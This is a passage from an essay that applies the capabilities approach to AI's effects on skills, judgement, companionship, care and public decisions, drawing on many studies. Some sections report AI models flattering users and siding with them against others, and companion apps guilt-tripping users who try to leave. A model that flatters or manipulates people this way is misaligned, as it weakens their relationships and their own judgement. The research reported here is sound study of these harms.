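People often learn skills at work by doing the job, so an assistant that does it for them may also keep them from learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers and a library none of them had used. Half could use an assistant running GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

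The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a large difference of 0.74 standard deviations, and was not significantly faster. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without, a slightly wider gap than 4.15 points implies. The groups differed most on questions about finding errors, probably because people without AI had made more errors and had to fix them.

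Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by what they did.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then let it take over | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
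| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The groups are tiny, and programmers who are more curious may both ask better questions and learn more. Still, the table shows that someone can get plenty of help and learn about as much as people who work alone. Newer agents write whole programs, so users have fewer occasions to stop and ask, and Shen and Tamkin expect the loss of knowledge to be greater with these agents. How much the loss matters depends on whether people still have to find the errors in the AI's code themselves.

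None of these experiments tested experts who already had the skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors in Poland with an average of almost 28 years' experience. Late in 2021, their four clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during bowel examinations. The software ran on some days and not on others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before its introduction with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

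This looks like experts losing an internal capability within months, but the study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male, which the researchers adjusted for. Tiredness was harder to rule out. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 in the second period. The average number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. Detection fell in all four clinics, but by very different amounts, according to The Hospitalist. A trial that introduced the software in some clinics and kept the workload equal in all of them could separate loss of skill from tiredness.

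The case also shows that one person's internal capability can be part of another's combined capability. A patient's chance of good health depends on what her doctor can see, including when the software is off.

### When AI help builds an ability

A tutor succeeds if the pupil can eventually manage without the tutor, so good AI tutoring should increase internal capability. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly assigned 274 people to get hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no help with mathematics problems. Only the people with ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those without help, although the difference between the two kinds of hints could have been due to chance. In Turkey, by contrast, hints had not raised exam scores, but the pupils without AI there had their textbooks and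 notes. Hints may therefore be much better than no help but no better than a book.

AI can also support a human teacher. *LLM Support for Tutors*, a news article, describes a trial in which an AI system advised tutors during online lessons. Of the pupils whose tutors had this advice, 66% passed their lesson's test, compared with 62% of the others. The least experienced and lowest-rated tutors benefited most. End-of-year exam results did not improve, perhaps because the trial lasted only two months. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools, expert tutors supervised the AI and could revise what it wrote, so a school that dismissed the teacher could not count on the same results.

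Tools designed for learning seem to help people learn more than general assistants do. *AI Cosmos* (2026) reports that people who used its purpose-built system learned more in the short term than people with a plain assistant, by 0.56 standard deviations. The margin of error runs from 0.10 to 1.05, so the advantage could be slight or very large. The advantage over an assistant told to act as a teacher was smaller and could have been chance. gentic.news' *GPT-4o Tutor Boosts High School Test Scores by 0.15 Standard Deviations* covers a randomised trial of a tutor that chose problems to suit each pupil. The 0.15 gain is nearly as large as the loss in Turkey, so the same family of models can help or harm by similar amounts, depending on what it does for the pupil.

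Some of this research comes closer to practical reason. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* studied AI-supported mentoring for disadvantaged pupils. The AI could not replace the pupils' answers with its own and had to focus on their strategies and on reflection. The study concludes that, under these rules, AI can help pupils regulate their own learning. A pupil who can choose an approach, notice that it is failing and try another has learned something she could also use to plan a career, but nobody followed these pupils long enough to see whether they used it that way.

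Not everyone wants a tutor. Karim needs his accounts done by Friday, and an assistant that answered every question with another question would annoy him. For work like this, it makes more sense to let him choose when to learn and to tell him what he is giving up, since he may not notice by himself. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) finds that people's use of AI depends on how much agency they think it gives them, and the Turkish pupils show how wrong people can be about such effects.

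### Handing over judgement

Sharma and colleagues' analysis of conversations with Claude comes closest to addressing people's ability to plan their own lives. In one of their examples, a user is deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. The assistant might mislead her about what lives there, pressure her into a judgement that does not reflect her values, or write a public comment for her that misstates her position.

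The researchers used another AI model to rate conversations from one week in December 2025. About 8% of those on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of these distortions, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. In the worst cases, users asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner loved them, and accepted the verdict without giving reasons of their own. Others sent messages exactly as the assistant had written them and came back for the next one, and some asked it to "think instead of me".

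Signs of actual harm were much rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018%, a user seemed to have acted against their own values. The researchers found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgement, but they could detect one only if the user said so in the same conversation, and someone who had adopted the assistant's values would be unlikely to say so.

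We cannot tell from these figures whether anyone's practical reason declined. Sharma and colleagues say that their concept concerns outcomes, not capacities, so a user who lets Claude write her public comment may still be able to write one herself. In Nussbaum's terms, they observed functionings rather than capabilities. People also ask friends what to do, and the study did not compare that with asking Claude. A person may also be entitled to choose this kind of dependence, as a soldier or a monk does.

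Research on lost skills has concentrated on mathematics and programming, but in the conversations, people seem most inclined to hand over final goals when they ask about love, family and health. Researchers should study whether frequent users become less able to decide for themselves in those areas.

### How secure a borrowed ability is

Capability security is a problem for Karim because his new ability depends on a company that could raise its price, withdraw the model or have an outage on the day his taxes are due. His own bookkeeping was not perfectly secure either, since he could have had a stroke. Otto's memory is failing, so his notebook makes his abilities more secure. Relying on a tool can therefore make an ability more or less secure, depending on whether the tool or the person is more likely to fail.

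The Polish study allows a rough calculation of what is at stake. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose that AI adds 8.1 points whenever it runs and that doctors' reliance on it costs 6.0 points whenever it does not. If it runs in a share *s* of examinations, patients as a group gain when

8.1 × *s* > 6.0 × (1 − *s*)

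which means that *s* must exceed about 43%. After the introduction, the software ran in 734 of the 1,382 examinations in the Polish study, or 53%. On these assumptions, the average patient was slightly better off. But a patient who came on a day without AI had a worse chance than she would have had the summer before, and she probably did not know that the day mattered. Nussbaum's concern for each person makes this a serious objection even if the average rises.

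A clinic could respond by making sure the software is always on, or by keeping its doctors in practice. According to Bastani and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration took the second approach with pilots, recommending that they use autopilot as little as possible because they relied on it too much. But the Polish doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI, so if AI did cause the decline, regular practice was not enough to prevent it. They may have needed feedback on what they had missed.

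Few skills are worth this much practice. If Karim's assistant disappeared, he could hire a bookkeeper for a month, provided he could still get his records. Keeping a copy of them would protect him better than practising bookkeeping one evening a week. A doctor in the middle of an examination cannot wait for a replacement, so her own skill matters more.

Practical reason needs stronger protection than either skill, because people use it to deal with every other loss. Karim can decide to hire a bookkeeper only if he can still recognise a problem, consider what he wants and choose how to get it. If he relied on the assistant for those things too, he would have no obvious way to start once it was gone.

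### A test that could settle it

How well people perform with AI is a poor guide to what they could do without it. When Wu and colleagues used performance during the AI phase to predict how well AI users would later do alone, they overestimated it. Yao (2026) makes the same point about programmers in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, since someone who practises with AI's help can produce the same work as someone who lets AI replace practice. Yao followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming website from 2018 to 2025 and checked which of them reached international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results suggest that users who had used AI to support their practice got through the qualifying rounds, while those who had used it as a substitute did not.

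Planning a life has no equivalent of the supervised contests that can test programming. Researchers could instead adapt Wu and colleagues' design, which measures the same people before, during and after they have AI. They might recruit people facing a real decision, such as whether to change careers, and randomly give them an ordinary assistant, an assistant that only asks questions, or no assistant. Some months later, once the assistants had been removed, interviewers who did not know who had used which would ask each person what she wanted, why, and what would change her mind. They would return after a year to see how she had dealt with a setback. Because a loss of skill matters less if practice quickly reverses it, the researchers would also repeat the skills test then to see whether lost abilities had come back.

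Supporters of Clark and Chalmers could object that taking the assistant away is like testing Otto without his notebook. Researchers could meet that objection by leaving the assistant in place and changing its advice. In an exercise without real consequences, it might recommend a plan that ignores something the person has said she cares about, such as living near her mother. If she notices and corrects the plan, the judgement is still hers, even if she would plan badly alone.

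The two tests would call for different remedies. Someone who plans well with the assistant but poorly without it mainly needs secure access to it. Guaranteed lifelong access would not help someone who accepts the plan that takes her away from her mother. She would need practice in questioning the assistant's advice, and perhaps an assistant that asks what she wants before recommending anything.

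## Affiliation: AI companions, care robots and human relationships

A woman who asks an assistant where to live might once have asked her mother or a friend, so using AI can change her relationships as well as her judgement. Affiliation, in Nussbaum's sense, means living with other people and being respected as their equal. A machine can help people reach one another, or it can replace their time together. Philosophers disagree about whether it could also be a companion itself. They were debating this before today's chatbots, when they used the capabilities approach to assess robots that care for older and disabled people.

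### Robots and the people who care

Jason Borenstein and Yvette Pearson argued that care robots could give more freedom to carers as well as the people they look after. A woman who can't lift a kettle, for instance, would no longer have to wait for her daughter to make tea, and her daughter could visit to talk instead of to do chores. Pearson and Borenstein (2013) later also argued that a well-designed robot could help children with disabilities develop the capability to play and help human carers understand these children better.

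The effect of care robots on residents' human contact depends largely on how a home uses the staff time they save. Suppose robots save a home with 40 residents ten hours of staff time a day. If the staff spend those hours with the residents, each resident gets another 15 minutes of company a day. If the home cuts ten hours of shifts instead, the residents get no extra company and lose whatever conversation came with the work.

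The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh considered several objections to care by machines, including that good care requires human contact, that the machines invade privacy, and that they fool people with "fake" care. He concluded that none of these justifies rejecting the technology altogether, but that they show we need fuller criteria for good care. He proposed capabilities as the criteria, with an emphasis on their social side. Human carers have to meet the same criteria, so a nurse who has six minutes to wash a patient and does it in silence also falls short.

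Shannon Vallor argues that caring for someone has moral value for the carer, who learns empathy and comes to see how people depend on one another. A son who leaves his father's care to a robot may miss this and lose some of his own affiliation. Vallor does not oppose care robots, because an exhausted carer can also lose his empathy, and a robot that does the physically demanding work might help him continue.

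Her argument could be misused to persuade women, who do most unpaid care, to keep doing it because it is good for their character. The son's freedom has grown only if he can do less caring without leaving his father neglected, and can also keep caring without losing his job. A robot may make the first possible, but he probably needs paid leave for the second.

### Dignity in care

Amanda Sharkey opens her discussion of dignity by describing an old lady who sits alone stroking a robot seal and has had no human visitors for days. A humanoid robot brings her food, tries to chat about the weather and encourages her to eat, so she may be very well nourished. Sharkey uses the capabilities approach to distinguish robots that give frail older people more opportunities from robots that cut them off from essential ones. She thinks the approach has advantages over other accounts of dignity, but that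 it needs to be adapted to the last part of life, with more evidence about older people's circumstances.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow is more pessimistic. In *Robots in aged care*, he imagines a home where automatic wheelchairs take residents to the dining hall and a machine between an octopus and a car wash bathes them. He considers this a dystopia even if the residents are happy, because they need recognition and respect, which robots cannot give.

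A machine seems unable to give a person recognition, but it can't look down on anyone either. A man who needs help on the toilet may find a robot less humiliating than a stranger. Nussbaum's list requires the social bases of self-respect, which depend on the whole care arrangement and not only on the machine. If the man can choose a robot in the bathroom and human company at dinner, the robot spares him humiliation. But if residents who pay privately get nurses while those on public funds get robots, the home treats the second group as less worthy of anyone's time.

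Later work has moved in this direction. Pareto and Coeckelbergh (2024), in *Social Assistive Robotics*, object that the ethics of these robots has focused on the individual user and the machine, and has relied on too narrow an idea of freedom. They also consider the political side of freedom. In the old lady's case, that would mean asking who decided how many carers her town could afford, and whether she had any say.

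### Does talking to a chatbot make people less lonely?

Most artificial companions are now software, and there is evidence that they can reduce loneliness, at least for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) found that people felt less lonely after talking to one, mainly because they felt heard. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a longer study in which participants followed a plan of regular, personal conversations with the companion app Replika. They were less lonely than a comparison group after one, three and five months, although that group had access to counselling and health education.

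Texting a human stranger may still ease loneliness more than talking to a chatbot. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot worked no better than the journal. According to PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*, the human pairs had met briefly beforehand and few of the students were very lonely. New students also have many potential friends nearby, unlike housebound people.

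The best-known trial, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks, varying whether it used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. None of these conditions significantly affected loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four, but they may have used it more because they were already struggling. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one is better than not using one.

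For *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of a large sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. The first group became lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with life, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, gives the number of participants as 12,365 and adds that people found the AI conversations pleasant. Someone's enjoyment of a chatbot is therefore poor evidence that it is helping her. But these people talked to AI because researchers asked them to, and the effect could be different for people who seek out a chatbot because they want company.

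Taking AI away has the opposite effect, even among people who use it mainly for practical tasks. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked 625 regular ChatGPT users from AI assistants for either one day or two weeks. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group's loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations, roughly enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to the 46th. The two-week group also saw more people in person, and their working hours did not change significantly. They were still less lonely two weeks after the block ended.

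Only 3.2% of the conversations that Zhao and colleagues collected concerned relationships or personal reflection, so companionship is unlikely to explain the result. Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have put to AI. Such requests may lead to personal conversation, as when a colleague helping with a spreadsheet mentions that her father is ill. However, participants knew they had given up AI, so they may have expected to feel better or made more effort to see people. The effects were small, and 42.3% of those who described their social lives afterwards reported little or no change.

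Evidence over a year is weaker because nobody assigned people to use a companion. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. In the second survey, users who were more involved with their chatbots spent less time with people, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. These were all measured at the same time, so the chatbots may have displaced friends, or people who had lost friends may have turned to chatbots. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a year-long study of adults in four countries, which suggests that loneliness led to more chatbot use and that more use led to greater loneliness. However, chatbot use did not predict a decline on a broader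 measure of social connection.

The results are easier to reconcile considering what the chatbot replaced. It can comfort someone who would otherwise be alone, but the average French adult already had someone to eat dinner with.

### Teenagers

Adults who use a companion app have usually learned how to make friends and apologise to them, so they already have what Nussbaum calls an internal capability. Teenagers are still developing it. In ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026), the psychologist Thao Ha says that teenagers learn relationship skills through emotionally charged moments with friends, partners and family. A companion that is never hurt or bored offers little practice in these skills. The same article cites a Pew survey in which 64% of American adolescents used chatbots.

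The worry resembles the one about the Turkish pupils who got their answers from a chatbot and then did worse in the exam, but there is much less evidence for it. The large trials of 2026 studied adults, and a skill such as making up after a quarrel is harder to test than algebra. Researchers could follow teenagers as they move to a new school, where they have to make friends again, and compare those who had used companions heavily with similar pupils who had not. A shy boy who rehearses a conversation with a chatbot before trying it with a classmate might well benefit.

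### Flattery and the other person's side

Affiliation includes seeing the other person's side, which is often hard after a quarrel, and many people now ask a chatbot for help. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 online forum posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

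Cheng and colleagues then tested how this flattery affects people. In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. Those who used the flattering model were 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two further experiments with imagined conflicts. Telling people that the advice came from an AI system made no significant difference, which suggests that labelling a chatbot as AI would not protect its users.

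The study measured intentions after a single conversation and did not check who later apologised. The models date from the period of GPT-4o, and newer ones may flatter less. However, an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), reports that the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. This bears directly on affiliation, since a friend who knows both sides might explain, for example, that the other person had just lost her job.

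Flattery can also make real friends seem worse by comparison. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Those who discussed personal matters with a flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their social lives than those who used a neutral one, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They spent just as much time with other people, so the difference would not have shown up in a measure of how often they met their friends.

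The difference is small, and in a separate experiment Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that one flattering conversation makes people blame the other person more. That is hard to reconcile with the drop in willingness to apologise. Perhaps people who feel fully understood just see less reason to have the difficult conversation. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. Companies that give users what they prefer will therefore tend to build flattering chatbots.

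### A widower and his neighbours

Suppose Arthur is 78 and his wife died two years ago. Six months ago he installed a companion app, and he now talks to it most evenings about cricket and his wife. His score on a loneliness scale that runs from 20 to 80 has dropped from 52 to 44. He used to see his neighbours five times a week and now sees them twice.

Arthur is better off in terms of satisfaction but worse off in terms of time spent with other people, which is one important functioning. Neither figure shows what he could do if he wanted company, and people in very different situations could have the same two figures.

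| What happened | Could he have company tomorrow? | What this means for his affiliation |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbours still invite him, but he likes quiet evenings | Yes | He has kept the capability and uses it less |
| He declined so often that they stopped asking, and someone else has his place at cards | Probably not | The app has helped to close an option |
| His closest friends on the street moved away before he got the app, and he can't drive | No, and he couldn't before | He was already short of company, and the app eases the loneliness |

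To find out which row applies, someone would have to ask Arthur whom he could ring if he fell ill, and whether that person would come. It also matters whether he can hear well enough to follow a card game, and whether there is a bus. What he says he wants is relevant but may mislead, because people who are never invited anywhere may stop wanting to be.

The first row is less secure than it looks, because people keep the capability for affiliation partly by exercising it. A friendship that nobody keeps up tends to lapse, whereas a person who doesn't vote for ten years can still vote in the eleventh. This makes Nussbaum's advice to secure the opportunity and leave the functioning to choice harder to follow here. It would be absurd to make Arthur play cards, but an app could reasonably ask him now and then whether he has seen anyone this week, and remind him that it is Thursday and the game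 starts at seven.

Commercial apps may do the reverse. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites an audit of six companion apps, five of which responded to users' goodbyes with manipulation, such as making them feel guilty or hinting that they would miss something. If Arthur stays home because the app made him feel guilty about leaving, staying home is not simply his own choice. Designers can avoid such tactics. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) varied the strength of a model's relationship-seeking behaviour and included versions that avoided relationships with users. A company that builds a clingy companion has therefore made a design choice and can be asked to justify it.

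Arthur's evenings with the app can affect his neighbours too. If the woman next door is also widowed, she has one fewer person to talk to. An audit of the app's users would not include her loss, because she has never used it. Arthur has also lost someone to look after. He may grow fond of the app and worry about it, but he can't bring it soup or drive it to the hospital. Affiliation includes being able to show concern for others, and lonely people often lack chances to do that as well as sympathy from others.

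### When the alternative is nobody

Defenders of AI companions can fairly reply that many people have no card game or other gathering to go to. If Arthur's friends had moved away, the app would add an option without removing any, and withholding it to protect human connection would leave him sitting in silence. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used an AI companion and reported less loneliness, though some of them might have felt better anyway. The bioethicist Nancy Berlinger thinks a chatbot can't replace human relationships, but she also says that "it's not nothing".

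The capabilities approach supports giving Arthur the app if he wants it, but it doesn't support concluding that he then has enough. He still lacks the company of other people, so he still has a claim on his society. This matters most when money is short. A council that measured only loneliness scores might see Arthur's score drop by eight points and close the lunch club he could have reached if someone had offered him a lift.

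The reply is also weaker if it depends on Arthur's isolation being permanent. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* distinguishes an automated partner from video calls with people one knows and online groups where one can meet others. Some robots offer both automated and human contact. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, Murayama and Takase (2025) recruited 73 lonely people aged 65 or over who lived alone for a trial in and around Tokyo. The small humanoid robot they tested for four weeks reminded people of daily tasks and let them talk with their families and with human operators. Any relief from such a robot comes partly from people, and an operator who notices that Arthur sounds unwell can send someone to check on him.

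Nobody yet knows how well companions work for the most isolated people. Studies of robots for older adults are small. *Wired for companionship* (Mehrabi and Ghezelbash, 2025) found 19, with 1,083 participants in total, an average of 57 per study. *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports that people with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being, but they may have sought support because they were already unhappy.

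A useful trial would recruit people who see almost nobody and randomly offer each person a companion app, a weekly human visitor, both, or a place on a waiting list. After six months, the researchers would ask how lonely they felt and whom they could call on for help. If people with only the app felt less lonely than those on the waiting list and could name as many people, defenders of companion apps would be right about this group. If they felt less lonely but could name fewer people, the app would be reducing the few contacts they had left.

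## Control over one's environment: public decisions, politics and work

Suppose Arthur's council uses an AI system to decide which lunch clubs to close, including his. Nussbaum thinks he should be able to do something about it, because control over one's environment includes participating effectively in political choices. This capability also has a material side, which includes having the chance to find work and being treated as a human being at work.

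### Good decisions that nobody can question

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, considers public decisions that rely heavily on algorithms. By "algocracy" he means a system of government in which algorithms structure and constrain how people can take part, which can happen without any machine seizing power. His argument has three steps:

1. A legitimate way of making public decisions must let people take part in it and understand it.
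2. The more it relies on algorithms, the less people can do either.
3. Relying on algorithms therefore threatens its legitimacy.

Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on both results and procedure, so a council could choose the right clubs to close and still lack legitimacy. He adapts the argument from the philosopher David Estlund, who pointed out that if only results mattered, the best-informed people should rule everyone else.

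Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm assigns each item to wherever there is shelf space, so very different products sit side by side. The method is efficient and its purpose is easy to understand, but workers can't find anything without the software's directions.

Danaher thinks people under a government's power need to know more than a system's purpose. If the council tells Arthur only that its system closes the clubs whose loss will do least harm, he has nothing to dispute, but if he learns that it counts winter attendance, he can reply that the bus didn't run last winter. He needs to know which factors matter, though he doesn't have to follow every calculation. This information can be hard to get because companies and governments often keep it secret, software that learns from data may not yield an explanation, and several programs may interact in ways that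 are very difficult to work out.

Danaher accepts that algorithms can help an understaffed tax office find evaders and may be less biased than officials, so he doesn't recommend abandoning them. But he doubts the usual safeguards. A human reviewer can't check reasoning that she can't follow, and if only specialists can follow it, power passes to them. An AI assistant might explain the council's system to Arthur. But Danaher notes that in teams of humans and chess computers, top players could be a handicap because they second-guessed the computer too readily. Citizens might likewise do best by deferring to their assistants, and would then have no greater part in the decision than before.

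*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* objects that opacity makes a government illegitimate only if it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. This seems right about many cases. Few people lose anything by not knowing how a city times its traffic lights, whereas someone who can't find out why her benefits stopped can't appeal. But effective participation is on Nussbaum's list, so a system that shuts people out deprives them of a capability even if no other harm follows. Most people will never examine most public decisions, but they need the opportunity to examine the ones that matter to them and a way to change them.

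### How a fraud label spread

Thousands of Dutch parents had no such opportunity. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the Dutch tax authorities looked for fraud in a childcare benefit introduced in 2005. The state paid the benefit in advance and calculated each family's entitlement afterwards. From 2013, a self-learning algorithm gave applications a risk score, and applicants without Dutch citizenship got higher scores. If the system selected a family, the authorities suspended the family's payments, and a civil servant reviewed the file but could not see what had produced the score.

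The civil servant could label a parent a fraudster for any mistake, however small. A missing signature was enough for the authorities to reclaim everything they had paid. Parents who asked what was wrong with their documents often got no answer. The civil servant was reviewing the algorithm's selections, as many proposals for safeguards require a human to do, but neither she nor the parent had the information to challenge them.

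The same mistake could cost a poor family much more than a rich one. The state refunded up to 96% of childcare costs for low-income parents and 33.3% for high-income parents. Suppose two families each spent €8,000 on childcare and forgot the same signature. At these rates, the poorer family would owe €7,680, almost three times the richer family's €2,664. If a parent labelled a fraudster owed more than €3,000, the authorities automatically assumed intent or gross negligence and refused to let her pay in instalments. The poorer family, if labelled fraudsters, would therefore have to repay the full amount at once.

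Debt left some parents unable to pay the rent or mortgage, and they lost their homes. It led others to lose their jobs, become ill from stress or divorce. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) quotes a victim who told a parliamentary inquiry about feeling ashamed, and said that most people nearby did not know what had happened and still don't. Keeping such a secret also makes it harder to ask friends for help.

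The label was a corrosive disadvantage in Wolff and de-Shalit's sense, because it harmed so many other capabilities. The harms made one another harder to repair. A parent who can't afford childcare may have to give up work, and without wages she can't repay the debt. In Nussbaum's terms, the accusation undermined the social bases of self-respect, since the state was telling honest people that they were cheats. The compensation some parents later received could not restore everything they had lost. One parent told an independent Dutch commission that debts can be repaid sooner or later, but the time with a son was gone.

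The Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen studied families whose children the authorities had taken into care. In *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025), it concluded that in almost all the families it spoke to, the scandal had disrupted family life so badly that a child was eventually removed. Parents were often too ashamed to explain the debts, and some children thought they were to blame.

Other evidence is less clear. *Breder kijken dan het kind*, the Dutch Child Protection Board's review of its own work, puts the number of children removed from affected families at about 3,000. It cites government inspectors who found no evidence that being a victim of the scandal had, on average, led to more child protection measures, though they could not rule this out for individual families. The Board examined 61 files in which it had asked a court to remove a child. All recorded some form of child abuse,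 and the Board could not show that suspicion of fraud had been a reason for any request.

The two inquiries had different weaknesses. The commission relied heavily on what families remembered, while the Board interviewed no parents or children and used files written by staff who did not routinely ask about money. Both concluded that financial trouble had probably made existing problems worse. This finding supports calling the fraud label corrosive, but it doesn't show how many children would have stayed at home without it.

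The algorithm was only one cause of the scandal. Amnesty International says its report covers only a small part of what went wrong. The parliamentary inquiry blamed the cabinet, parliament, the agencies and the courts for treating mistakes as fraud and then failing to protect people. The tax authorities also had to recover enough money to pay for their new methods of detecting fraud, which gave them a reason to find it where there was none. The algorithm affected who came under suspicion, but suspicion ruined families because of the law and how officials acted. A model that ignored nationality would have removed one serious injustice but left families exposed to the others.

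### Amsterdam's attempt to do better

Amsterdam tried to build a fairer system for screening welfare applications. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the attempt in detail, based on the city's code and on tests the city ran for the journalists. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of its investigations, and avoid bias. It chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. The model used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, none explicitly about sex or race, and sent applications with a risk score above 0.56 to an investigator. Investigators could ask for bank statements, summon people to meetings and visit their homes.

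The city first tried the model on past applications, with no consequences for the applicants, and had experts check the ones it flagged. The results differed by citizenship:

| What the city could compare | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of those flagged who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
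| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Three of the measures suggest bias against people without Dutch citizenship. Dutch applicants fared worse on the fourth, since a larger share of those flagged among them had nothing to investigate. As with the retailer's job applicants, no programmer could equalise all the measures at once. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it cared most about how an unjustified investigation affects people.

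To reduce the gap between nationalities, the city changed how much weight each past case had in the model's training. It gave cases that needed investigation more weight if the applicant had a Western nationality and less otherwise. For cases that did not need investigation, it did the reverse. On the test data, most of the gap disappeared. However, full-time parents had already been more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and that difference grew.

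In 2023, Amsterdam used the corrected model on real applications for about three months. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The number of investigations rose, but they were hardly more likely to find a problem than under the old method. The city had said it would use the pilot to decide whether the new method was better for its citizens, and in November it shelved the system.

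The training data partly explains the failure. More than half of its cases had needed investigation, but caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people, so the model overestimated how many people needed investigating. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of investigations, but Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. The old process was also unfair, because caseworkers had wrongly investigated women more often than men.

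Amsterdam deserves credit for testing its model in public and stopping when it failed. Its openness also shows that governments can avoid some of the secrecy that worries Danaher. But the city measured fairness by how wrongful suspicion was distributed between groups. A capabilities audit would also examine how suspicion affects each person. The Dutch parents lost their homes, but someone whose payments continue while a named official helps her correct a form may only have to give up an afternoon. Making investigations less harmful protects everyone the model wrongly flags, whichever group they belong to.

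In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts similarly suggests that it might be better to prevent fraud than to keep refining ways to detect it. She would address the deeper causes of discrimination before adjusting the software. Clearer forms would also prevent many honest mistakes, the kind that did most to ruin Dutch families.

### Chatbots and voters

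Voters can change the laws behind such systems, but AI can influence how they vote. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk to an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in an election. In the United States in 2024, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, more than video advertisements usually achieve. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland in 2025.

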